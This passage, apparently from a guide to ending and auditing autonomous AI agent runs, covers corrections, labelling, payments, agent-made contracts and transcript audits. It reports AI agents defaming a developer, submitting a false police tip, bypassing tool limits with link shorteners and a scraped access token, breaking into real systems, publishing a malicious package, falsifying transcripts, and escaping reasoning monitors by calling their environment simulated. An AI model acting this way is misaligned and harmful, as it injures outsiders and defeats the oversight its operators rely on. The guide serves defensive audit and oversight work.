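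This test leads to different results for AI Village's two batches of emails. Apologising to everyone who received a thank-you email would have meant sending hundreds more unsolicited emails. Replying to those who complained and publishing a statement for everyone else would have been enough. Abramov, one of those who complained, had asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. The emails about Heifer went to only a few dozen recipients but were more serious, because a charity might have adopted the tool based on an endorsement that didn't exist. Each recipient should have received a short correction.

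A correction to an attack on a person can spread the accusation. If it links to the original, it sends new readers there, and Shambaugh's experience suggests that some of them will believe the accusation. The team should ask the person before publishing anything and describe the accusation in no more detail than necessary.

Silence isn't safe either. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account, and he believes it worked, at least for now. He already understood how such agents operate and had time to respond. Most people would lack that knowledge or time, so whoever ran the agent should do this work. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologising "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. With his reputation at stake, an unconditional apology that named the false claims would have been more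 useful to him.

A person should write and send these messages. An agent that exaggerated in the first email may exaggerate in the second.

### Labelling content when the agent publishes it

Withdrawal is much easier if every item already shows where it came from. A useful label identifies the content as an agent's work, names the person or organisation responsible, and includes a monitored contact address and a code for the run. If the shop's product page and 11 emails all contain the same unusual code, the team can search for it and find copies it didn't know about, provided the label was copied with the text. Recipients who want something removed also know whom to ask.

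The email to Pike was incompletely labeled. It disclosed that the sender was an AI system and gave AI Village's web address, which helped Willison trace it. But the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. The omission was more serious with MJ Rathbun's account. People could tell that it belonged to an agent, but nobody could find the operator to ask them to take the attack down. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents traceable to their operators.

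Labels are also hard to add later. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files*, a draft not yet adopted as guidance, recommends recording the agent and the exact model with each code change. It uses "Assisted-by" if a person decided the substance and "Generated-by" if the agent did, because reviewers find that difference hard to reconstruct afterwards. Someone withdrawing an agent's contributions from a project with thousands of changes could search for "Generated-by".

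The Apache draft explains that, since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers of AI-generated text meant to inform the public to disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The draft therefore tells agents to write drafts and leave publication to people. It also warns that approving an agent's work without reading it gives no protection, even though it produces the paperwork.

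Software should add the label, not the agent, as with the owner tags on cloud resources. The draft describes agents routinely separating copyright notices from the code they cover while tidying a file, so that people who later use the code can't tell there was ever a notice. A label can spoil an experiment on how people respond to an agent they think is human, but a team that omits labels for that reason is deceiving people who never agreed to take part, and it will have to use its own records to find every page and message.

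## Settling payments, subscriptions and agreements

The shop's team has dealt with the product page and the emails, but it still has to settle the card payments, the subscription and the agreement with a designer who is working on a logo. Money already charged to the card is fairly easy to trace. The agent's promises are harder to find, because they don't appear on a bank statement until the shop pays.

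### How final a payment is

A payment is final once the sender can't get the money back without the recipient's agreement. How soon that happens depends on the type of payment.

| Payment | When it becomes final | Who can return the money |
|---|---|---|
| Card | When the time for disputes runs out, often after about 120 days | The seller, or the bank after a dispute |
| Bank transfer | Within seconds for an instant payment, usually the same day for a wire | The recipient, with a few exceptions for errors |
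| Cryptocurrency | When the network has confirmed it, about an hour for Bitcoin by the usual convention | Only the recipient |
| Prepaid balance | When the team loads it, unless the terms allow refunds | The company that holds the balance |

When someone pays by card, the bank first sets the money aside, and the seller collects it later, sometimes after several days. After that, the seller can give a refund, or the cardholder can ask the bank to reverse the charge. US law gives consumers 60 days to dispute a credit card charge in writing, counted from the first statement that shows the error. The card networks' own rules are often more generous. Because the 60-day right covers consumer credit, a company generally has to rely on the networks' rules and its agreement with the bank.

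Card disputes are meant for goods that never arrived, wrong amounts and unauthorised charges, not for an agent's foolish purchase. Because the team gave the agent the card, disputing the charge as unauthorised would probably fail, and would be unfair to a seller who delivered what the agent ordered.

Bank transfers give the sender less protection. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a US wire, the sender's bank can do little more than ask for the money back. The slower system that American employers use to pay wages allows reversals within five banking days, but only for errors such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount.

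With cryptocurrency, there is usually no bank to ask to reverse a payment. Any permission the agent gave a blockchain program to withdraw tokens from a wallet usually stays in force until someone revokes it. Anyone who has copied the wallet's key can spend from it, so the team should move whatever is left to a new wallet.

A prepaid balance, such as advertising credit, is money the team has already paid. The team can lose no more than that balance unless someone has switched on automatic top-ups. A card with a low limit is the best choice for most runs, because it is the only one of the four that gives the team a real chance of recovering money from an unwilling seller.

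### Closing the money side

The order is:

1. Freeze every means of payment.
2. List the charges that are still pending.
3. Cancel renewals.
4. Pay what the run owes.
5. Reconcile the account.

The team should freeze the card but not close it yet, because refunds normally go back to the card that paid. Freezing is also safer than telling people or agents to stop spending. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes a real shop run by an AI agent, where an employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. The agent agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. The card still worked, and the seller had no way of knowing that the agent had withdrawn permission.

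Pending charges are amounts that the bank has set aside but the seller hasn't yet collected. The final amount can differ from the pending one, for example when a supplier adds shipping. The team should note each pending charge and check it again a month later.

Freezing or replacing a card may not stop subscription renewals. Some banks let recurring charges through on a frozen card, and card networks can automatically pass a replacement card's number to sellers. The team therefore has to cancel with each seller and save the confirmation. Sellers may not make this easy. In July 2025 a US appeals court struck down, on procedural grounds, a federal rule that would have required them to make cancelling as simple as signing up.

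Freezing the agent's card doesn't cancel a debt, even if the freeze blocks every charge, because the debt comes from the agreement. If the shop agreed to twelve monthly payments and the second is declined, the seller can send an invoice, add a late fee if the terms allow one, and eventually pass the debt to a collector. The team should therefore pay what it owes from its own account while the agent's card stays frozen.

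To reconcile the account, the team matches every line on the statement to a row in the effects register. If the shop started with $500 and the register shows $160 of spending, the balance should be $340. If the bank shows $311, someone has to find the missing $29, which may well be a purchase a subagent made by another route. The team also checks that every promise in the register has a payment, a cancellation or a date by which one is due.

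### When an agent's acceptance binds the team

A US company can't get out of a contract merely because software agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, covers programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract.

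Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable. UETA's official comments start from the rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

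Whether there was an agreement still depends on ordinary contract law. The shop's agent promises nothing by asking a supplier for a price, but if the designer offers a logo for a fixed fee and the team's agent replies "Agreed, please start", the team very probably has a contract. Even without a contract, US courts can enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, to the extent that fairness requires.

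A company may have to pay for a chatbot's false statement even if the chatbot promised nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The case is early and much cited, but limited. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information, not because the chatbot had made a contract.

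The law is less settled when an agent does something its operator has forbidden. Suppose the team had told the shop's agent never to commit more than $100, and it promised the designer more. If a human employee exceeds a secret limit, the company is usually still bound if the other side reasonably believed the employee had the authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in this sense. Under either approach, the team probably owes the fee if the designer didn't know about the limit.

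Under the UNCITRAL model law, a party can't rely on an agent's action if the party knew or should have known that the operator could not reasonably have expected it. So a customer who tricks an agent into selling a $100 item for $1 would have a weak claim to the sale, but an ordinary customer who sees a 20% discount would have a good one. Many disputes will fall between these two cases.

Courts also have to decide whose knowledge of a mistake counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The majority asked what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades, with one judge dissenting. That test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it fits a language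 model badly because nobody who built the model or wrote its instructions had any particular price in mind. UETA's 1999 comments left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if programs ever began to act autonomously.

When a language model acts on each side of a deal, the problem arises for both parties. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's staff, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself. Its owner had allowed it one purchase under $5, which is a good example of a clear limit on what an agent may agree to.

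The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, an August 2026 article, suggests that the harder question of liability will arise only when no person or company is behind an agent. Someone running an experiment is less likely to face that problem, because a person or company almost always started the run, and all the texts above point towards making that party pay.

### What the shop could owe

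In the shop example so far, the subscription costs $40 a month, the team can cancel it, and the designer is owed $120. In a second version, the agent takes a one-year plan at $49 a month, because the monthly plan costs more, and offers the designer $300. It has spent $160 by the end of day 5, including the first month's payment.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already spent | $160 |
| 11 more monthly payments of $49 | $539 |
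| Promised to the designer | $300 |
| **Total exposure** | **$999** |

Outstanding promises total $839, but only $340 is left on the card, so the team is $499 short. Its total exposure is almost exactly twice the $500 it thought it was risking.

Someone who looked only at the card would miss this. If the original version of the shop had also spent $160, its exposure would be $280, and the two card balances would be identical. The difference is in the subscription's terms and an email to a designer.

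The card's limit doesn't help much because it applies only to payments. It would eventually make a payment fail, but the agent could still write to ten designers and promise each of them $300, which would add $2,700 to the team's exposure even if the agent paid nothing.

The main defence is to require a person's approval for each commitment. The team can also count promises against the budget as soon as the agent makes them, as many public bodies do to control their spending. Money spent, money promised and the new commitment together must not exceed $500. The one-year plan costs $588, so the software would have refused it even if the agent had not yet spent or promised anything. This works well for a checkout page that shows a price, but a promise in an email is only text, and any filter that looks for promises will miss some.

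Every email the agent sends can end with a line stating that no order or offer is binding until a named person confirms it in writing. A recipient who has read that line can't easily claim to have relied on the agent alone. The line doesn't help when the agent clicks "accept" on a seller's terms, and it may put off some suppliers, but I expect few teams would regret including it.

### Project Vend

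Most of these problems appeared on a harmless scale in Anthropic's experiments with a small office shop. *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, decided what to stock in a refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office and set the prices. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real email.

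Under that design, Claudius could order goods, but it could make promises only to Anthropic's staff and partner, so nobody outside that group could be left waiting for a delivery or a payment.

Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and then into lowering prices it had already quoted. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave one away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A team closing such a shop can't assume the latest announced policy covers every earlier customer, because some may still hold a code or a lower quote.

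For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had invented. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did. If a real account matches the invented one, the money would go to a stranger and may be hard to recover, because the customer authorised the payment.

The agent's memory of its agreements was also unreliable. It claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The team should therefore use the agent's notes only to identify the other parties, then ask them what the agent agreed to.

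In December Anthropic published a second post, also called *Project Vend* (2025), about newer models and more locations. Claudius could now browse the web and create links for customers to pay in advance, but it still couldn't make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. These checks protected the money but didn't prevent an attempt to make a contract that could have cost far more than the stock.

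An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Another agent, which Anthropic had appointed as chief executive, was enthusiastic. It proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a baseline of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they then cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. If p is the price in January, the shop would owe:

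400 × (p − 0.65)

At $1.30 a pound the shop would owe $260, and at $2.60 it would owe $780. Signing the contract would have cost nothing, but the possible loss had no upper limit. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the agent cancelled the plan. An illegal contract is usually unenforceable, so the shop might have escaped the loss anyway. With an ordinary fixed-price order, the shop would not have had that defence.

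Claudius also tried to hire a security officer. It offered an employee who had reported shoplifting the job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off when another employee said it had no authority to hire.

The chief executive agent was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Store credit is easy to overlook when closing a shop because it costs nothing on the day the agent grants it, but the holder loses it if the shop closes without paying it out. Prepaid orders also need to be settled before the shop closes.

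### Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and, according to its launch post as quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, left its AI agent, Luna, to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna received $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit.

The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years. This was the largest commitment in the experiment, at 2.7 times the agent's budget, and people made it before the agent bought anything. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted a local report that $60,000 of the budget was left. If the rent started when the shop opened, 31 months of rent remained, or $232,500. A landlord who found a new tenant would lose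 less, so Andon Labs might be able to settle for a smaller sum.

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs gave Luna authority over supplier contracts. Luna lists some of its deals in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote for Andon Market's website after 13 days. They include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreements to sell local artists' work, and Luna says no person approved them first. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but the kinds of deal are plausible. The artists' work is sold on consignment, which normally means that the artist owns each piece until a customer buys it. When the shop closes, someone has to return the unsold pieces and pay the artists for the sold ones.

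Customers have relied on the shop too. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

The staff are better protected than the suppliers. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed the candidates by phone, and a co-founder told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes made an offer after about three minutes. But Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs both full-time workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. This is a good arrangement because the workers can hold a real company to its commitments, whatever Luna does.

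The company tested it in August. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An agent can forget a promise to a supplier in the same way, which is another reason to keep the register outside the agent.

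It is much less clear what will happen to the staff when the experiment ends. The Next Web's detailed account of the arrangement mentions no notice period, severance pay or other job for them at that point. California law alone won't give them much protection, because it generally lets an employer end a job without notice or severance. The shop was still open when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) came out on December 2, so Andon Labs has time to say what will happen to them.

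*Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes an earlier Andon Labs experiment that went less well for the worker. The company's office agent, Bengt, hired a person to assemble gym equipment, gave instructions by phone and watched through a camera. Bengt paid the worker but didn't disclose that it was an AI. If the run had ended before the payment, the worker would have had to pursue the money without knowing that the employer was an AI agent that was no longer running.

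Other people may soon have to deal with such promises. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, the system behind its businesses, which gives agents access to email, phones and banking. Anyone who hands a business to Pion will probably be held responsible for what the agent agrees to.

### Cancelling, honouring or paying compensation

The team can cancel each outstanding promise, honour it or pay compensation. The law sets a minimum but isn't a sufficient guide. Workers and suppliers didn't agree to take part in an experiment, and may have turned down other work or bought materials because they believed the agent.

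Suppose the shop's designer turned down another job worth $250 to make the $300 logo, and can't get it back or find other work for those days. Cancelling without payment would leave the designer $250 worse off than if the agent had never written, so compensating for that loss would cost the team $250. Paying the full $300 costs only $50 more, gives the designer what the agent promised, and gets the team a logo. The team should pay it, even if it never uses the logo.

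The two amounts measure a person's loss differently. One compares their current position with where they would be if the agent had kept its promise, and the other compares it with where they would be if the agent had never made one. Contract law normally uses the first measure. A team that wants to treat people fairly should pay the higher amount, because a person who gave up a better job for the agent's offer can lose more than the agent promised.

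The subscription is different because honouring it means paying $539 for a service that nobody will use, to a company that loses little when one small customer leaves. It makes sense to explain the situation and offer, say, two more months' fees, or $98. The seller can refuse, since the shop agreed to a year. If it accepts, the whole run costs $160 + $300 + $98 = $558, which is still $58 over the cap.

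Suppliers fall somewhere between the two. A supplier that has set aside ordinary stock can usually sell it to someone else, so a prompt cancellation may cost it almost nothing, but each day of delay makes that less likely. If the supplier has already printed the shop's name on 200 boxes, it can't resell them, and the team should pay for them.

The team must not honour some promises as written. If someone had worked five hours at the $10 an hour Claudius offered, the right payment would be at least the legal minimum wage for those hours, not $50. The team should also cancel a contract like the one for onions and return anything the other side has already paid.

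Jobs need the most care because a person may have left another job to take one. A team that lets an agent hire should include an end date and a notice payment in the offer, and have a person rather than the agent sign it. Two weeks' notice pay at $25 an hour and 40 hours a week is $2,000 per worker, which the team should keep where the agent can't spend it.

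## Auditing a finished run for effects that were missed

The shop's team has now ended, withdrawn or settled every effect it knows about. It learned of most of them from the effects register, which lists only actions that passed through the tools the team was watching. An audit looks for the rest. The steps are:

1. Read the transcript and list every action that changed something outside.
2. Collect records that the agent didn't write, such as network logs, card statements and platform histories.
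3. Match the two lists.
4. Check each effect on the live system.
5. Repeat the audit after a delay.

Ideally, the auditor hasn't seen the register, because people working from a list tend to stop looking once they have checked everything on it. The team can compare the audit's results with the register at the end. Someone should also start saving records from outside services on the day the run ends, since many delete their logs after a few weeks.

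### Reading the transcript

The auditor should list all tool calls that could have changed something, whether or not they look harmful. These include calls that send, post, submit, buy, create, edit or delete. The list should also include such calls that ended in an error or a timeout, because the action may have gone through anyway.

The transcript doesn't always show what a call did. A single command can run a program that sends fifty messages, so the auditor has to read the program as well. If the agent used a browser, the transcript may record only a click at some point on the screen, and the auditor needs the screenshot to tell whether that click opened a menu or placed an order. Each subagent has its own transcript, and the parent's transcript may contain only the subagent's final report.

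Even requests that seem only to read data can have lasting effects. Anthropic's October report on unintended actions includes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits on their page-loading tool, and a shortened link normally stays on the service that created it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another case from that report, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The query may not have changed anything, but the agency could reasonably ask for the fee. The list should include any reading that relied on access the agent wasn't supposed to have.

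### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. During an automated test, it had been instructed to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages concerned the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

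According to Bot Mutiny's account of Anthropic's report, the test's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but left Claude free to submit forms. Most people would call a false sighting in a murder case a destructive submission. But an auditor searching the transcript for logins, purchases and deletions would have found none, and could easily have passed the run. A search for everything the agent submitted would have found the false tip.

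Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had been reviewing old transcripts since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and ending with tests it considered less risky. That order makes sense if the main worry is a break-in. To find lasting effects, it would be better to start with the runs that could reach the most outsiders, so a test on random web pages would be among the first reviewed.

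The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Anthropic told them about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then searched the website's records and found the submission marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had never forwarded it to investigators.

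This case shows why an audit needs two kinds of record. The transcript showed that the model had sent the tip but not what happened to it afterwards, which was in the police record. The name and contact fields in that record were blank, so it gave the police no obvious way to trace the tip to Anthropic.

Novaknown adds that Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip, so the process that had produced the false tip remained in use for 72 days. In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the department hadn't processed any of them when they came to light. If the same kind of test produced them all, finding the first by the end of July could have prevented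 the other 19.

### Why the agent's own summary is the weakest source

Agents often finish a run with a summary of what they did. The summary helps an auditor find their way around a long transcript, but it is not a reliable list of effects because it can leave out any number of them. For example, "Contacted several suppliers" could describe two emails or eleven. The summary also adds almost no evidence, because the agent writes it from the same text that the auditor already has.

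An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown reports that several times it submitted a form by mistake because it expected a confirmation page to come next. An agent that made this mistake could write in its summary, in good faith, that it had submitted nothing.

The agent's reasoning during the run is more detailed than its summary, but it can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated and the monitors accepted this.

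Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run in isolation. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the run. An auditor, whether a person or a model, should therefore read the tool calls and their results first, with the agent's reasoning hidden, and write down what each call did. The reasoning is helpful later for understanding why the agent did it.

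The tool calls and results in a transcript can also be unreliable, because agents can falsify parts of it, as some did in OpenAI's evaluations. The transcript is safest when the surrounding program writes it where the agent can't edit it.

### Matching the transcript to outside records

An outside record is useful if the agent neither wrote it nor could change it. No single record covers everything.

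| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | Connections from the agent's machines, including those made by scripts | Usually the content of encrypted traffic; anything running elsewhere |
| Mail server log | Messages sent and received, even if the agent deleted its own copies | Mail sent from other accounts |
| Card statement | Purchases and renewals | Free accounts and unpaid promises |
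| Cloud bill | Machines, functions and storage that cost money | Anything within a free allowance |
| Platform history | Changes to a page, repository or account, with their times | Platforms the team doesn't know the agent used |

AISI discovered its July incident through the first of these. Traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, set off an alert. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its malicious code proposal. They couldn't have learned about the proposal from the traffic alone, but without the alert they might not have opened that transcript for weeks.

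The auditor should match the two lists by order number, message number or address where possible, because times are less reliable. A card statement may show a purchase three days late and under the name of a payment company, and servers often record times in a different time zone from the agent's machine.

| Where the effect appears | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The action happened | Compare the recipient, amount and content |
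| Transcript only | The action failed, or the collected records don't cover it | Look on the live system |
| Outside record only | The agent used a route the team wasn't watching, or someone else did it | Find out which process was responsible and what else it did |

An effect that appears only in an outside record is the most useful find in an audit, because the agent may have caused other effects the same way. For example, the shop's team could have found an unexplained $29 charge when it reconciled the card. If a subagent spent that money on a website template, the auditor should review everything else that subagent did, including actions that cost nothing.

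The people affected by a run may not notice, so a lack of complaints can't substitute for an outside record, and a team that waits for a complaint may never get one. The Philadelphia police knew nothing about the tip, and Anthropic learned in July that the two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the break-ins.

### Checking the live system, then checking again

The auditor should next look at each effect where it actually is, to confirm that anything the team removed is also gone for outsiders and that anything it chose to keep is still as the team left it. Some effects are visible only to the organisation that holds them. Anthropic couldn't have opened the police's tip records, so it could only check by asking.

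A single check on the day after the run will miss effects that take time to appear. Suppliers reply late, pending charges change, and a subscription shows up only when it renews. A later audit should come after the slowest cycle of anything the agent used. For the shop, a check a week after the run would catch most late replies. Another on about day 65 would cover the mailing service's renewal on day 30 and the card statement showing that charge. If the agent registered anything that renews yearly, such as a domain name, someone also needs a reminder eleven months later.

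It helps to have a different person do the second audit, or at least to start it from a different record. Someone who repeats the same search will probably miss the same effects.

### Searching thousands of runs

A person can carefully read the transcript of one five-day run, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can't do this for all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company had monitored some high-risk tests, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

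Sampling works well for finding common behaviour but often misses rare incidents. If a team reviews a random 10% of its runs, it has a 90% chance of missing an incident that happened in a single run. The break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 happened in four runs, and the same review would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of missing all four.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search, with the help of AI agents, all 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which involved six runs in total. Anthropic searched quickly because it wanted to disclose any incidents soon.

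The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. That run had not been included in the search. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently.

The search had a gap because it relied on beliefs about which runs could have had internet access. The break-ins had happened because people were wrong about which test machines could reach the internet, so the search could repeat the original mistake. Network logs would have been a better guide to where to look, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

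The next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as the first, and included training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

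That is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's transcripts contain few other break-ins of this kind, but weaker evidence about lasting effects in general. An initial scan for network addresses could miss a run in which the agent used a tool that needs no address, such as one that charges a saved card. The conclusion also covers only severe cases, and a team closing a run needs to know about mild effects too. Anthropic published the conclusion on September 9, 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict it, because a false tip is much milder than a break-in.

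AISI worked in the opposite direction, starting from one known incident and widening its search. It first reviewed all 122 runs of the test involved, using automated scans and expert readers. The Record reports that these runs contained more than 212,000 messages. AISI then turned to past tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages.

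The old transcripts had about 100 messages each, compared with more than 1,700 in the July runs. An agent has fewer opportunities to stray from its task in a shorter run, so even if an audit of the old transcripts found no problems, AISI would learn little about runs that last for days. Old transcripts are also harder to audit because the matching network logs may no longer exist.

People can wrongly dismiss what an automated search finds. When Anthropic checked its training environments for flaws, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A second person should check a sample of the dismissed warnings, which takes little time and shows whether the first reviewer dismissed them too quickly.

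### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | When the agents acted | When someone found it | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations, one through the PyPI package | April 2026 at the earliest | July 24 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | Anthropic, by searching transcripts |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 182 to 242 days | Anthropic, after gathering transcripts for METR |
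| Actions against real people and projects during AISI's test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | 3 days or less | AISI's security staff, through a network alert |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Anthropic, by reviewing transcripts |

The table shows a range where Anthropic gives only the month. In every row, the organisation that ran the test found the problem, although in AISI's case a maintainer had already rejected the malicious code.

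The network alert was by far the fastest, but alerts are mainly good at catching unusual traffic. AISI's agent sent data through Tor, which is unusual on a test machine. The police tip was a form on an ordinary website, and in a network log it would have looked like the thousands of page visits around it. To find ordinary-looking actions like this, someone has to go through the transcript, and judging by the table, that can take months if nobody has set a date for it.

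### Estimating how many effects are still missing

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, can estimate how many effects an audit missed. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

For an audit, the transcript is one catch and the outside records are the other. If the transcript reveals T effects, the outside records reveal O, and B effects appear in both, then the estimated total is:

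N = T × O / B

Suppose an auditor who hasn't seen the shop's register finds 20 effects in the transcript and 15 in outside records, with 12 in both. The transcript therefore contained 12 of the 15 effects in the outside records, or 80%. If it contained 80% of all effects, the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25, the same as 20 × 15 / 12. The auditor has found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different effects, so about 2 remain unfound. The shop actually left 25 effects, so the estimate is correct in this example.

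With numbers this small, the estimate could easily have been wrong. If the auditor had recognised only 11 of the matches, it would have been about 27. The usual margin of error for these figures runs from 23, the number already found, to about 28. The auditor should conclude that there are probably a few more effects and look for them, starting with the register.

The calculation also assumes that an effect's presence in one source doesn't change its chance of being in the other. This is rarely true. A purchase with a long email exchange is easy to find in both, while a form submitted by a background script may be in neither. The sources then overlap heavily because they miss the same effects, and the estimate comes out too low.

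Suppose a subagent's script had also submitted 10 web forms from a machine whose network log nobody kept, and the transcript recorded only that the script had started. The real total would be 35 effects. The auditor would still find 20 effects in one source, 15 in the other and 12 in both, and would still estimate a total of 25. Having found 23 distinct effects, the auditor would conclude that 2 were missing, when 12 were.

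The estimate can also be too high. If the outside records are mostly card statements and the transcript search mostly finds emails, few effects will appear in both. With an overlap of 5, the estimate would be 60. A result like this usually means the two sources cover different things, not that 30 effects are missing.

The formula can give a reassuring estimate even when its assumptions fail, as it does for Anthropic's searches. The July search found three incidents, the September search found four, and three were in both, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. But both searches used AI to read transcripts, so both would have missed an incident that left no clear sign in a transcript. The people running the later search already knew about all four incidents. And the July search could not have found the January incident, because it hadn't included that transcript. Bot Mutiny reports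 that when Anthropic tested its new tools on the unintended actions in its October report, the tools blocked all of them. That is encouraging, but this test also used cases the company already knew about.

A team can reduce the problem by choosing sources that fail in different ways. For example, a mail company's log is a much better second source than the register, because the program that fills in the register usually writes the transcript as well.

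A team can also test the auditor. Before the run, a colleague sets up five harmless effects on the team's own accounts, such as a scheduled job that does nothing, without telling the auditor. If the auditor finds only three, the audit is probably missing many other effects too. Finding all five is less informative, because people tend to plant the kinds of effect they would think to look for.

### Work built on what the team removed

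Finding and deleting an effect may not be enough if something else has already used it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes this problem in a personal research project, an autonomous program built from language models that was supposed to learn to recognise songs at live concerts by the band Goose. The program proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and decided what to study next.

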